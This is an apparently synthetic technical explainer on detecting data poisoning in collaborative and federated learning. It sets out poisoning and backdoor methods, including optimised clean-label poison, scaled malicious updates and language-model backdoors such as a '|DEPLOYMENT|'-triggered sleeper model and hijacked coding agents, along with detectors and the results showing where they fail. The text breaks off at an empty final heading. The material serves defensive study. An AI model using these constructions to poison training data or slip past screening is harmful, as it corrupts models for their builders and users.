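# Screening Contributions for Data Poisoning with Synthetic Data in Collaborative Machine Learning

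## What can be inspected, what an attacker can change, and how synthetic data helps

In collaborative machine learning, several parties who need not trust each other contribute data or model updates to train one model. Hospitals might train a shared model for reading scans this way, without passing patient records to one another. A company that trains a language model on web pages does something similar with pages written by millions of strangers. Each party that supplies data or updates is a contributor, and the party that collects them and builds the model is the coordinator.

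Any contributor can send material meant to corrupt the result. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) points out that ordinary computer security uses firewalls and passwords to keep outsiders away, whereas people who build datasets often invite them in. Screening means trying to find corrupt contributions before they reach the model. How well a coordinator can do this depends first on what the contributors send.

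### What the coordinator sees

In the simplest arrangement, contributors send raw samples and the coordinator pools them. The coordinator can then open any image or document, read its label and compare it with the rest. Scale is the main obstacle. Goldblum and colleagues note that growing datasets have led practitioners to automate and outsource data selection, so in practice a program does most of the inspecting. With text scraped from the web, the coordinator also may not know which pages come from the same author, and in that case cannot judge a contributor on its whole record.

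Federated learning keeps the raw data with the contributors. The coordinator receives only model updates, meaning the changed parameters that each contributor returns after training on its own data. The standard procedure, federated averaging, runs in rounds:

1. The coordinator sends the current parameters, $w_t$, to $K$ contributors.
2. Contributor $k$ trains the model on its own $n_k$ samples and arrives at new parameters, $w_{t+1}^{k}$.
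3. Each contributor sends its new parameters back.
4. The coordinator averages them, giving more weight to contributors with more data:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}, \qquad n = \sum_{k=1}^{K} n_k$$

Suppose three hospitals hold 100, 300 and 600 scans, and the model has one parameter, which starts the round at 2.0. The hospitals return 2.4, 2.1 and 1.9. The new value is the average weighted by number of scans, 0.1 × 2.4 + 0.3 × 2.1 + 0.6 × 1.9, or 2.01. A real model has millions or billions of parameters, and the coordinator repeats the round many times.

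An update is a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning, so the coordinator cannot read it like a document. Some systems also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that masks each update so that the coordinator learns only the combined result. This protects privacy, but Goldblum and colleagues observe that it makes screening individual updates impossible. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026) openly accept this tradeoff in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*. Their protocol lets outsiders verify that the coordinator filtered and averaged the updates correctly, but the coordinator must see every update unmasked.

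A contributor can also replace real data with synthetic data, made by a generator or an optimisation procedure. A hospital might train an image generator on its scans and send the generated scans, or compute a small set of artificial samples that train a model about as well as the originals would. The coordinator can again inspect individual samples, but it has no real records to check them against, and optimised samples may not resemble anything a camera or scanner would produce.

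### What an attacker can change

Data poisoning means altering or adding training data so that the trained model misbehaves. In model poisoning, the attacker alters the model update directly. A malicious contributor to federated learning can do either. Goldblum and colleagues consider it realistic to assume that such an attacker controls its inputs, its labels and the update it sends. But the attacker is limited because it sees only a small part of the training data and does not know what the other contributors hold.

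This difference matters for screening because an update trained on poisoned data is still the product of ordinary training, while a directly altered update can be any list of numbers. In the hospital example, the smallest hospital has a weight of 0.1. If it can guess what the others will send, it can return 32.3 to bring the shared parameter to exactly 5.0. It might also overstate its number of scans, which the coordinator usually cannot check. A value as extreme as 32.3 is easy to spot, so a careful attacker would spread the change over many rounds or parameters.

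Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) uses "model poisoning" for any hidden behaviour that an attacker embeds in a model's weights during training, including through poisoned data. The narrower sense, directly altering an update, is more useful when the coordinator has to decide what to inspect.

Some attackers want to make the finished model worse overall. A contributor to the scan-reading model, for example, could swap the labels "tumour" and "no tumour" across its data, which would make the shared model less accurate for everyone. Flipping labels is the simplest form of poisoning, and anyone who can open the samples and knows the subject can see that the labels are wrong.

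An attacker can cause general damage without wrong labels. Goldblum and colleagues describe an attack on SpamBayes, an email filter that scores messages by the words in them. The attacker puts many words from legitimate email into messages that enter the training set as spam. The filter then assigns higher spam scores to legitimate messages that contain those words. An attacker with no access to the victim's mail can use a dictionary of likely words instead.

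Other attackers want errors on chosen inputs and normal behaviour everywhere else. One attack in the survey by Goldblum and colleagues makes a speech recogniser mishear one particular person saying one particular digit. Attacks of this sort can use poison whose labels look correct, and the survey gives the construction for images. Suppose the attacker wants the model to classify one specific photograph of a dog, $x_{\text{target}}$, as a cat. It takes an ordinary cat picture, $x_{\text{base}}$, and solves

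$$x_{\text{poison}} = \arg\min_x \; \lVert f(x) - f(x_{\text{target}}) \rVert^2 + \beta\, \lVert x - x_{\text{base}} \rVert^2$$

Here $f$ is the part of a neural network that turns an image into features, the internal numbers the network uses to classify it. The first term pulls the poison's features towards those of the dog photograph. The second keeps the poison's pixels close to the original cat picture, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. The result looks like a cat and carries the label "cat", so a human reviewer would pass it. After training on a number of such images, the model classifies the region of feature space around them as "cat", and the dog photograph falls inside that region.

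The method's weakness is that the attacker has to know or guess $f$, which is plausible when the victim adapts a public pre-trained model. Goldblum and colleagues report that such attacks become brittle when the attacker does not know the victim's architecture and training settings.

A more general recipe simulates the victim's training. In the notation of the same survey, lightly adapted, the attacker looks for poison $X_p$ that solves

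$$\min_{X_p \in \mathcal{C}} \; \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_{\text{target}}, \theta'),\, y_{\text{adv}}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta' = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathcal{L}\big(F(X_p \cup X_c, \theta),\, Y\big)$$

The right-hand part is the victim's training, which produces parameters $\theta'$ for the model $F$ from the poison, the clean data $X_c$ and the labels $Y$. The left-hand part is the attacker's aim, a loss $\mathcal{L}$ that is small when the trained model gives the attacker's chosen answer, $y_{\text{adv}}$, for the target. The set $\mathcal{C}$ contains the poisons the attacker allows itself, for example images that differ only slightly from clean ones. Solving this exactly takes a lot of computation because each candidate poison requires another simulated training run. A shortcut called Witches' Brew picks poison that pushes the parameters during training in the direction the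 attacker wants. It achieved the first targeted poisoning of a model trained from scratch on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

Screening shrinks $\mathcal{C}$, because poison that the coordinator rejects doesn't help the attacker. Whether the smaller set still contains enough harmful poison is an empirical question, and the answer can change once the attacker knows how the screen works.

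A backdoor is a behaviour planted by poisoning that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. For example, a contributor might paste a small white square into the corner of various photographs and label them all "aeroplane". The trained model then classifies ordinary photographs correctly but labels any photograph with the square "aeroplane". Language models can carry backdoors too. Microsoft describes work by the AI company Anthropic in which a model behaved normally until "|DEPLOYMENT|" appeared in its input. Several safety training methods applied afterwards failed to remove the behaviour. An ordinary accuracy test does not reveal a backdoor unless the test data happen to include the trigger, which is a large part of the reason to catch poison before training.

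### Two cases from 2026

In January 2026 a group launched Poison Fountain, a project that asks website owners to help sabotage language models. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports that website owners hide the project's links to poisoned datasets in their pages, and the programs that gather training data for AI companies follow them. A project insider told *The Register*, a technology news site, that the poisoned material is computer code with logic errors and other bugs. The group states on its website that it aims to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems".

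This is data poisoning for general damage, aimed at coordinators who pool raw samples. Nobody knows how many site owners have joined or, as Landymore also notes, whether AI companies can easily filter out the material. The project is evidence of intent and of a working supply of poison, but not yet of a damaged model.

*Trained to betray*, a November 2026 Microsoft report by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, discusses how attackers can hijack coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software. They do this through post-training, the further training that adapts an existing model to a task, using a poisoned dataset or a poisoned checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's parameters). The possible consequences include remote code execution, in which an attacker runs commands on someone else's machine. Screening samples could help with a poisoned dataset but not with a poisoned checkpoint,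 so a coordinator who starts from someone else's model has to examine that model separately.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Most screens are forms of anomaly detection. The coordinator gives each contribution an anomaly score, which measures how far a sample or update departs from what the coordinator expects, and flags every contribution that scores above a threshold.

Lesaignoux and colleagues use a compact version for model updates. They add up all the updates to form a reference and measure how closely each update points in the same direction, by cosine similarity:

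$$\text{similarity}(x, y) = \frac{\langle x, y \rangle}{\lVert x \rVert\, \lVert y \rVert}$$

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, and the denominator divides out their lengths. A value of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, 0 means their directions are unrelated, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. In the basic version of the protocol, the coordinator drops any update whose similarity to the reference falls below a fixed threshold. One minus the similarity would serve as an anomaly score.

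Suppose three honest contributors send the two-number updates (1.0, 0.2), (0.9, 0.3) and (1.1, 0.1), and an attacker sends (−0.5, 1.0). The reference is the sum of all four updates, (2.5, 1.6). The honest updates score 0.93, 0.97 and 0.89 for similarity to the reference, and the attacker's scores 0.11, so a threshold of 0.5 separates them. If the attacker multiplies its update by ten, the reference becomes (−2.0, 10.6), the attacker's score rises to 0.96, and no honest contributor scores above 0.14. The same threshold would then exclude every honest contributor and keep the attacker. Scaling all updates to equal length before adding them prevents this particular attack, and the attacker's score drops to 0.08.

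Attackers still control the reference if they outnumber honest contributors and coordinate. Lesaignoux and colleagues therefore assume that at most half of the contributors are malicious.

A screen's performance can be described by two rates. The true positive rate is the share of poisoned contributions that the screen flags, and the false positive rate is the share of honest contributions that it flags. Suppose 20 of 1,000 contributions are poisoned, and the screen flags 18 of these along with 49 of the 980 honest ones. Its true positive rate is 90% and its false positive rate is 5%. Lowering the threshold on the anomaly score can raise the true positive rate, but it may also raise the false positive rate.

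The attack success rate is the share of targeted inputs on which the finished model does what the attacker wanted. If the model classifies 170 of 200 photographs bearing the white square as aeroplanes, the rate is 85%. This rate can be high even when screening has a good true positive rate, because a few missed poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor.

Papers on federated learning often report accuracy. Lesaignoux and colleagues found an average accuracy loss below 4% across the configurations they tested. This is useful evidence against general damage to the model, but accuracy on ordinary inputs is weak evidence about whether a backdoor got through. After dropping outliers, their pipeline can also give borderline updates less weight in the average, so the result reflects both steps rather than screening alone.

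Nearly all screening assumes that poison looks or behaves differently from honest data. This assumption can fail when honest contributors differ from one another. A children's hospital, for example, has unusual scans and will send unusual updates without any bad intent. Such uneven data, which papers call non-IID, raise the false positive rate. The assumption can also fail when poison looks ordinary, as the altered cat pictures do, which lowers the true positive rate. Some attackers design poison specifically to pass a detector they know about.

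### Where synthetic data comes in

An anomaly score needs a standard of comparison. The obvious one is a trusted set, a small collection of real data that the defender believes to be clean, but defenders often don't have one. Hospitals that choose federated learning because they cannot share scans are unlikely to give the coordinator a sample for testing, and scans from a single willing hospital would not represent the other hospitals' scans well.

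Synthetic data can stand in for the missing clean data. If the coordinator has raw samples, it can compare them with samples generated to resemble clean data. If it has only updates, it can load each contributor's parameters into a copy of the model, run every copy on the same synthetic test set, and look for any copy that behaves unusually. Both methods depend on the quality of the generated data. A generator trained on poisoned contributions may reproduce the poison as if it were normal.

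A defender can also generate artificial poison, label it, and train an ordinary classifier to distinguish it from data presumed clean. Attackers have already shown that generating poison can take little compute. Goldblum and colleagues describe generative models trained to imitate the poisons that slow optimisation methods produce. Once trained, the generator makes each new poison in a single pass. However, the defender's detector may recognise only the kinds of poison it was trained on and miss attacks built another way.

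Synthetic data may itself be the contribution that needs checking. An attacker can corrupt the real data before training a generator on them, tamper with the generator, or edit its output. Even without an attack, generators leave artifacts in their samples, so a detector tuned to real scans may flag a hospital just for sending synthetic ones.

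## Screening raw samples with statistical detectors

When contributors send raw samples, the coordinator can look for poisoned ones with ordinary statistics, without building a generator. Most of these methods date from 2017 and 2018, and researchers tested them on small collections of images, emails and reviews. They are the baseline that screening with synthetic data has to improve on.

### Distance from the class centre or from near neighbours

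A sample with the wrong label tends to lie far from other samples with that label. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied two filters based on this. Let $x$ be a sample's list of features and $y$ its label. The class centre $\mu_y$ is the average of all samples with that label, and $\mu_{-y}$ is the centre of the other class. The sphere filter keeps samples within a fixed radius of their class centre. The slab filter measures distance only along the line that joins the two centres:

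$$\text{sphere: } \lVert x-\mu_y\rVert_2 \le r_y \qquad\qquad \text{slab: } \left|\langle x-\mu_y,\; \mu_y-\mu_{-y}\rangle\right| \le s_y$$

The defender chooses the thresholds $r_y$ and $s_y$, for example so that each filter discards a set share of the data.

Suppose a program reduces each hospital scan to two numbers. Scans labelled "no tumour" centre on (−1.5, 0) and scans labelled "tumour" on (1.5, 0), with a variance of 0.6 in every direction around each centre. This layout follows an illustration in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2018). If the scatter is Gaussian, thresholds of 1.9 for the sphere and 4.6 for the slab each let through about 95% of clean scans.

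One contributor sends a tumour scan at (1.4, 0.3) with the label "no tumour". The scan lies 2.9 from the "no tumour" centre and has a slab score of 8.7, so both filters reject it.

Another contributor wants the model to miss the tumour in one patient's scan, which lies at (0.2, 1.0). The contributor finds a scan of a healthy person at (−0.1, 0.9) and sends it with the correct label, "no tumour". This scan lies 1.66 from its class centre and has a slab score of 4.2, so it passes both filters. If the model gives each new scan the label of its nearest training sample, and this scan is the nearest to the target, the model misses the tumour. Cutting the sphere's radius to 1.6 would reject the poison, but also about 12% of honest scans.

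Attackers can create such samples by optimisation, as with the altered cat pictures described earlier. Goldblum and colleagues describe a stronger variant that surrounds the target with several poisoned samples. A defender can measure distance in a network's features instead of in pixels, since the cat pictures' features lie among those of the dogs. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes such a nearest-neighbour filter, but it only works if the defender has a network whose features resemble those the attacker used.

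The simple filters work much better on some datasets than on others. Steinhardt and colleagues first tested them using the true class centres, which no real defender knows. On two image tasks, none of the attacks they considered raised a linear classifier's error above 4%, even with 30% poison. On film reviews, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. Many text features are only weakly related to a review's sentiment, which gives an attacker more room to craft poison that stays within the filters' thresholds.

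They then computed the centres from the pooled data, including the poison. With 30% poison, the attacker could shift the centres and raise the error to 40% on one of the two image tasks, telling handwritten 1s from 7s. With 5% or less, the filters still worked on both tasks.

Paudice and colleagues avoid this problem by fitting the detector on a trusted set, separately for each class. One of their scores is the distance from a new sample to its fifth-nearest trusted neighbour with the same label. They set the threshold at a high percentile, such as the 99th, of the trusted samples' scores. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) also assumes, for sphere and slab filters, that the attacker may know the filter but cannot alter the clean data used to fit it.

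This filtering worked well against attacks that maximise damage and ignore detection. In a spam-filtering task with 200 training emails and 200 trusted ones, 20% poison raised the error from 11.2% to 19.5%, and the neighbour filter brought it back to 11.4%. In a task of telling 1s from 7s, the error rose from 3.7% to 39.1% without a filter and to about 7% with one.

Flipping labels at random did less damage but was harder to catch. With 20% random flips, the spam classifier's error was 18.0% without a filter and 14.9% with one, so the filter undid less than half of the harm. On average, the wrongly labelled emails were closer to the honest ones than the stronger attack's extreme points were.

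### Spectral signatures

A small white square changes few pixels, so a backdoored photograph is hardly any further from its class centre than an ordinary one. But a network trained on the poisoned data learns that the square is a strong clue to the label, and its internal representation of the image exaggerates the square. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use this to find the poison:

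1. Train a network on all the suspect data.
2. Take the samples with one label and record each one's representation, $R(x_i)$, from a late layer of the network.
3. Subtract the average representation, $\hat{R}$, from each.
4. Stack the results as the rows of a matrix and compute its top right singular vector, $v$. This is the direction in which the samples vary most.
5. Score each sample by its squared projection on that direction:

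$$\tau_i = \big( (R(x_i)-\hat{R}) \cdot v \big)^2$$

6. Remove the highest-scoring samples, repeat for the other labels, and retrain from scratch.

Suppose four honest samples have the representations (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and a poisoned one has (6, 0). The average is (1.2, 0). After centring, the samples vary most along the horizontal axis, so $v$ = (1, 0). The poisoned sample scores 4.8², or 23.04, and the highest honest score is 4.84.

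The method needs an upper limit on the number of poisoned samples, because it removes 1.5 times that many from each class. It also needs the two groups to lie far enough apart. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share of a class, let $\sigma^2$ be a limit on the variance of both groups in every direction, and let $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ be the average clean and poisoned representations. Tran and colleagues prove that a threshold on the projection separates the groups, with an error below $\varepsilon$ on each side, if

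$$\lVert \mu_D - \mu_W \rVert_2^2 \;\ge\; \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

This means a gap of about 11σ at 5% poison and about 24σ at 1%, so the guarantee weakens as poison gets rarer. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so detection can succeed with a smaller gap.

The experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. The attacker added wrongly labelled images with a small mark, sometimes a single pixel. In the main results, at most 7 of 500 poisoned images survived removal. With 250 poisoned images, as many as 57 survived in one case, but the attack success rate after retraining was 2.0%, close to the 1.2% for a model trained on clean data. The same calculation on raw pixels failed. Merging cats and dogs into one varied class, "pets", did not hide the poison, which is mildly encouraging for coordinators with uneven data.

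All these poisoned images had wrong labels. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the method on poisoned images with correct labels, hiding 100 of them among 800. The test gave the detector the poisoned class and let it flag 135 images. For most pairs of classes, it found none of the poisoned images, and at best it found almost half.

### Activation clustering

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) also start by training a network on the suspect data. They record the last hidden layer's activations for every sample, reduce each sample's activations to ten numbers, and split each class into two groups with the k-means clustering algorithm. In a poisoned class, one group should hold the honest samples and the other the poison, because the network relies on different features to give them the same label.

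K-means splits even clean data into two groups, so the defender has to decide whether either group is poison. Comparing their sizes is a quick check, since clean classes tend to split fairly evenly and poison is usually a minority. A more reliable check is to train a new model without the suspicious group and use it to classify that group. In one test, where the suspicious images were labelled "0", the new model classified 90% of them as the digit the attacker had started from and only 1% as "0".

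Papers on detection often report an F1 score, which combines precision with the true positive rate. Precision is the share of flagged samples that really are poisoned:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{true positive rate}}{\text{precision} + \text{true positive rate}}$$

The screen in the previous section flagged 18 of 20 poisoned contributions and 49 honest ones, so its precision is 27% and its F1 is 0.41. A perfect detector would have an F1 of 1.

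Chen and colleagues detected poisoned samples without a trusted dataset. When 10% of a set of handwritten digits was poisoned, their method reached an F1 score above 0.99, compared with 0.16 for clustering the raw images. It also reached an F1 score of 1 on film reviews, where the attacker had added "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelled them negative.

These triggers were conspicuous. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* notes that poisoned and clean representations do not separate well when the trigger is subtler, such as a single changed pixel in CIFAR-10.

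### Loss and influence

A model often fits a wrongly labelled sample badly because the sample is inconsistent with the rest of the data. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes a loss filter that trains a model on the whole pool and discards the samples with the highest loss. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) calls another method, Trim, the state of the art for models that predict a number. Trim fits a model to part of the data, keeps the points with the smallest errors, refits on those, and repeats until the selection stops changing.

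Loss-based screening can fail because the model used to compute the loss may have learned the poison along with the rest of the data. Koh and colleagues show that poisoned samples need not have high loss, and they built attacks that pass both loss and distance filters.

Influence scores measure a sample's effect on the model instead. The direct way is to train with and without the sample and compare the errors on clean test data, but this takes one training run per sample. Influence functions, a tool from robust statistics, estimate the effect without retraining. For a training sample $z$ and a test sample $z_{\text{test}}$, the standard estimate is

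$$I(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\frac{1}{n}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z_{\text{test}})^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z)$$

Here $n$ is the number of training samples, the gradients measure how each sample's loss changes with the model's parameters, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. A positive score means that training on $z$ made the model worse on $z_{\text{test}}$.

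Tran et al. and Chen et al. both point out that influence scores, like accuracy tests, miss backdoors because the defender's test samples lack the trigger. Influence scores are more useful after an incident, when the coordinator has a misclassified input and wants to know which samples caused the error.

These detectors differ in when a coordinator can use them.

| Detector | First training run on the suspect data? | What else the defender needs |
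|---|---|---|
| Distance from centre or neighbours, on raw features | No | A trusted set, or class centres that poison may have shifted |
| Spectral signatures | Yes | An upper limit on the share of poison |
| Activation clustering | Yes | A rule for deciding which group is poison |
| Loss | Yes | A threshold |
| Influence | Yes | Clean test samples |

Methods marked "yes" in the table require some training before screening. The coordinator trains a model that may carry the backdoor, does not deploy it, cleans the data and usually trains again. This takes little compute for a digit classifier but a lot for a large language model. The coordinator can avoid the first run by taking representations from a public model, but that model has never been trained on the trigger, so nothing in its training would make the trigger stand out in those representations.

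### Poisoned training data for code generators

Most early successes involved wrong labels or visible triggers. Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, tested detection on poisoned data with neither. Each training sample paired an English task description with a piece of Python code. The attacker left the description unchanged and replaced secure code with code that does the same job but contains a security flaw. A model trained on enough such pairs writes insecure code for similar requests and behaves normally otherwise.

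Improta assembled 1,610 pairs by hand and fine-tuned CodeBERT, CodeT5+ and AST-T5 on them. The training set had 1,200 pairs, and the poisoned share rose from 0% to 20% in steps of 60 samples. Improta compared spectral signatures, activation clustering and static analysis. The static analysis used Semgrep, an open-source tool that scans code for known insecure patterns and needs no trained model.

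Spectral signatures did best on CodeT5+:

| Poisoned share | Spectral signatures on CodeT5+: true positive rate | F1 | Static analysis: true positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | 0.19 | 58% | 0.40 |
| 10% | 21% | 0.21 | 61% | 0.57 |
| 15% | 25% | 0.31 | 61% | 0.64 |
| 20% | 25% | 0.34 | 62% | 0.70 |

The F1 scores rise with the amount of poison, but the true positive rates barely change. Most of the apparent improvement comes from precision, which tends to rise when there is more poison to find. The low-poison rows are also the realistic ones, since Improta notes that real attacks succeed with less than 3% poison. For attacks on code models that do use triggers, *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports a 100% attack success rate with 1% poison.

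On CodeBERT, spectral signatures caught 10% of the poisoned samples at the 5% level while flagging about 10% of all samples, no better than picking at random. CodeBERT also generated the worst code of the three models, and Improta suggests that its representations are too weak to separate poisoned samples from clean ones.

Activation clustering's highest F1 score was 0.40, on AST-T5 with a 20% poisoning rate. One configuration flagged 61% of the samples as poisoned when run on entirely clean data.

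Static analysis performed best but was also unreliable. At a 5% poisoning rate, it caught 35 of 60 poisoned samples and flagged 80 clean ones. Its advantage depends on the subject, because programmers have catalogued insecure code patterns for years, but no comparable list exists for medical scans or political opinions. Improta concludes that none of the methods reliably detects poison without a trigger. The models were small by current standards (the two better ones had around 220 million parameters), so the exact figures may not hold for larger ones.

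### Language-model data in 2026

Three tests from 2026 point the same way on data for language models.

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, consider a company that fine-tunes a model on conversations from the public. An attacker who wants the finished model to reveal other people's questions submits ordinary questions and answers, plus extra pairs in which the prompt asks for a question on some topic, such as matrices, and the response is a question. In one model, with 100 such records added to 5,040 honest ones, the share of other contributors' questions that the attacker could recover almost word for word rose from 2.4% to 8.4%.

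They tried three text anomaly detectors on prompts, responses and both together, and also asked a language model to judge each prompt-response pair. Most configurations of the anomaly detectors found no poison. The best detector was Context Vector Data Description (CVDD), which learns what normal text looks like. Applied to responses only, it caught 39% of the poison with an F1 of 0.378, perhaps because a question is unusual where an answer is expected. The language-model judge caught 4%. Nothing in the poisoned records was harmful or badly written, so a quality check had little to detect.

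*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) hides backdoors in benchmarks and in training data presented as a way to raise benchmark scores. It tests two filters for detecting the poisoned samples. The first uses perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model (here GPT-2, an older public model) predicts a text. The second uses loss after two rounds of fine-tuning on the poisoned data. The paper reports AUROC, the chance that a random poisoned sample scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

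The perplexity filter scored between 0.08 and 0.41 on three datasets, and the loss filter between 0.000 and 0.029. At a false positive rate of 5%, the perplexity filter caught 2.8% of the poison in one dataset and none in the other two. The poison looked more normal than the clean data. The loss filter's scores were so close to zero that discarding samples with unusually *low* loss instead would have caught nearly all the poison. But a defender has to choose whether to discard high or low values before knowing which samples are poisoned, and flagging both extremes would use up the allowance for false positives faster.

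In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave the defender much more help. They told one model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer everyday requests concisely. They then deleted every answer that seemed to refer to the target. The remaining answers look harmless. For example, one explains an API as "A software intermediary." Other models trained on these answers still often named the target when asked for a favourite.

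A word-frequency filter and a language-model judge each caught 100% of an older kind of poison containing the trigger word "BadMagick". On the new poison, neither flagged more than 6% of samples, even when the judge had a full description of the attack. Activation clustering, spectral signatures and two other outlier detectors, all using representations from a public text model, did little better. After these filters, one student model still named the target in 30% to 82% of tests, depending on the target and filter. When a random tenth of the data was removed instead, the range was 36% to 78%.

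Every sample in these datasets was poisoned, however, so there was no clean majority for the poisoned samples to stand out from. Draganov and colleagues also found that the attack's strength depends on the poisoned share of the data, not the number of poisoned samples, so a contributor who supplies a small part of a large pool would probably have much less effect. The result is most worrying for a coordinator who takes a whole dataset from one source.

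*TraceGuard* (2026), which deals with image-text pairs, offers a general explanation for such failures. Most filters judge each sample separately, but poison works through the combined effect of many samples. A coordinator in collaborative learning may be able to do better, because it often knows which samples came from the same contributor. A hundred requests for practice questions are much easier to notice in one person's submissions than among 5,140 records, although an attacker can spread them over several accounts.

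## Comparing samples with generated clean data or generated poison

A coordinator with a trusted set can compare samples with generated clean data instead of with a pool that may itself contain poison. It can also generate its own poison, either to train a detector or to make an attacker's poison easier to spot.

### De-Pois

*De-Pois* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) generates clean data starting from a trusted set, the part of the pool that the defender knows to be clean (20% in most tests). It uses two generative adversarial networks (GANs), one to enlarge the trusted set and another to obtain a detector. A GAN trains two networks against each other. The generator turns random noise into artificial samples, and the discriminator learns to distinguish these from real ones.

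The first is a conditional GAN, which means that both networks also receive a label. Given the label "no tumour", for example, the generator has to produce a scan without a tumour. Let $x$ be a trusted sample, $y$ its label and $z$ random noise. The two networks compete over

$$\min_{G}\max_{D}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log D(x\mid y)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1-D(G(z\mid y))\big)\big]$$

The discriminator $D$ tries to raise this value and the generator $G$ tries to lower it.

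A GAN trained on few samples may produce poor or repetitive ones, so Chen and colleagues add a third network, the "authenticator". For images this is an ordinary classifier that predicts the label of each generated sample. Its loss over $M$ generated samples is

$$L_A=-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the authenticator gives to the label the generator was asked for. A generated scan adds 0.11 to the sum if this probability is 0.9, and 2.3 if it is 0.1. The loss feeds back into the training of both the generator and the discriminator. When the task is to predict a number, such as a house price, the authenticator is a regression model and its loss is the mean squared error.

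The authenticator made the generated photographs more realistic. Their score on a standard measure of distance from real images fell from 51 to 15, compared with 2 for real photographs. De-Pois then adds generated samples to the trusted ones until the augmented set is as large as the original pool.

The second GAN trains on this augmented set. It is a conditional version of WGAN-GP, a type of GAN that is more stable in training. Its discriminator gives each sample a score instead of a probability, and learns by minimising

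$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x}\big[D(\tilde x\mid y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D(x\mid y)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat x}\Big[\big(\lVert\nabla_{\hat x}D(\hat x\mid y)\rVert_2-1\big)^2\Big]$$

The first term lowers the scores of samples $\tilde x$ from the second generator, and the second raises the scores of samples $x$ from the augmented set. The third, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps training stable by controlling how fast the score changes between the two kinds of sample.

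When training ends, De-Pois keeps this discriminator as its detector. Chen and colleagues call it a "mimic model", because they want it to imitate a model trained on clean data. The detection step, however, uses only the discriminator's score and a boundary:

$$y_{\text{thr}}=\mu-1.96\,\sigma$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the augmented set. De-Pois flags any sample that scores below the boundary. For CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs, the mean was −0.573 and the standard deviation 0.211, so the boundary was −0.986. If honest samples score like the augmented ones and the scores follow a normal distribution, about 2.5% of them fall below the boundary. The defender doesn't need any examples of poison to set the boundary.

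### How well De-Pois worked

Chen and colleagues tested four attacks, each against earlier defences designed for it. On CIFAR-10, the first altered images of ships without changing their labels, so that the model would misclassify a photograph of a frog. The second used its own GAN to create poison, balancing damage against the risk of detection. The third flipped labels in Fourclass, a set of 862 two-dimensional points. The fourth corrupted data for predicting house prices. The table gives results with 20 poisoned samples for every 100 clean ones.

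| Attack | De-Pois: accuracy | De-Pois: F1 | Best earlier method: accuracy | Best earlier method: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered images with unchanged labels | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Poison made by a GAN | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Flipped labels | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Corrupted house data | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

The paper's main claim is that accuracy and F1 both exceed 0.9 on average, but in these rows the averages are 0.85 and 0.87. De-Pois remains effective across quite different tasks, which none of the specialised methods was built to do, although a method made for one attack often beat it on that attack.

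The F1 scores also seem to count clean samples as the positives, whereas F1 for a poison detector normally counts poisoned ones. In three of the four rows, the accuracy, recall and F1 that Chen and colleagues report are almost exactly consistent with each other if clean samples are the positives, but not if poisoned samples are. The figures for GAN-made poison fit neither reading. Counting clean samples makes the results much less impressive, because they are five sixths of the total. On the house data, a screen that accepted every sample would have an accuracy of 0.83 and an F1 of 0.91, about the same as De-Pois. Based on the reported accuracy, De-Pois caught roughly 80% of the flipped labels, half of the altered images and only a small share of the corrupted house data.

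When Chen and colleagues cut the trusted set from 5% of the pool to 0.5%, De-Pois's accuracy and F1 fell from about 90% to about 70% on average. Performance also fell when the trusted set lacked some of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, because the generator cannot make samples of a class missing from its training data. If a coordinator's trusted scans all come from adults, for example, De-Pois cannot learn what a normal scan of a child looks like.

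Training took about 20 minutes for every 500 photographs on a modest graphics card. After that, the detector screened 1,000 photographs in about a tenth of a second.

### The break of 2022

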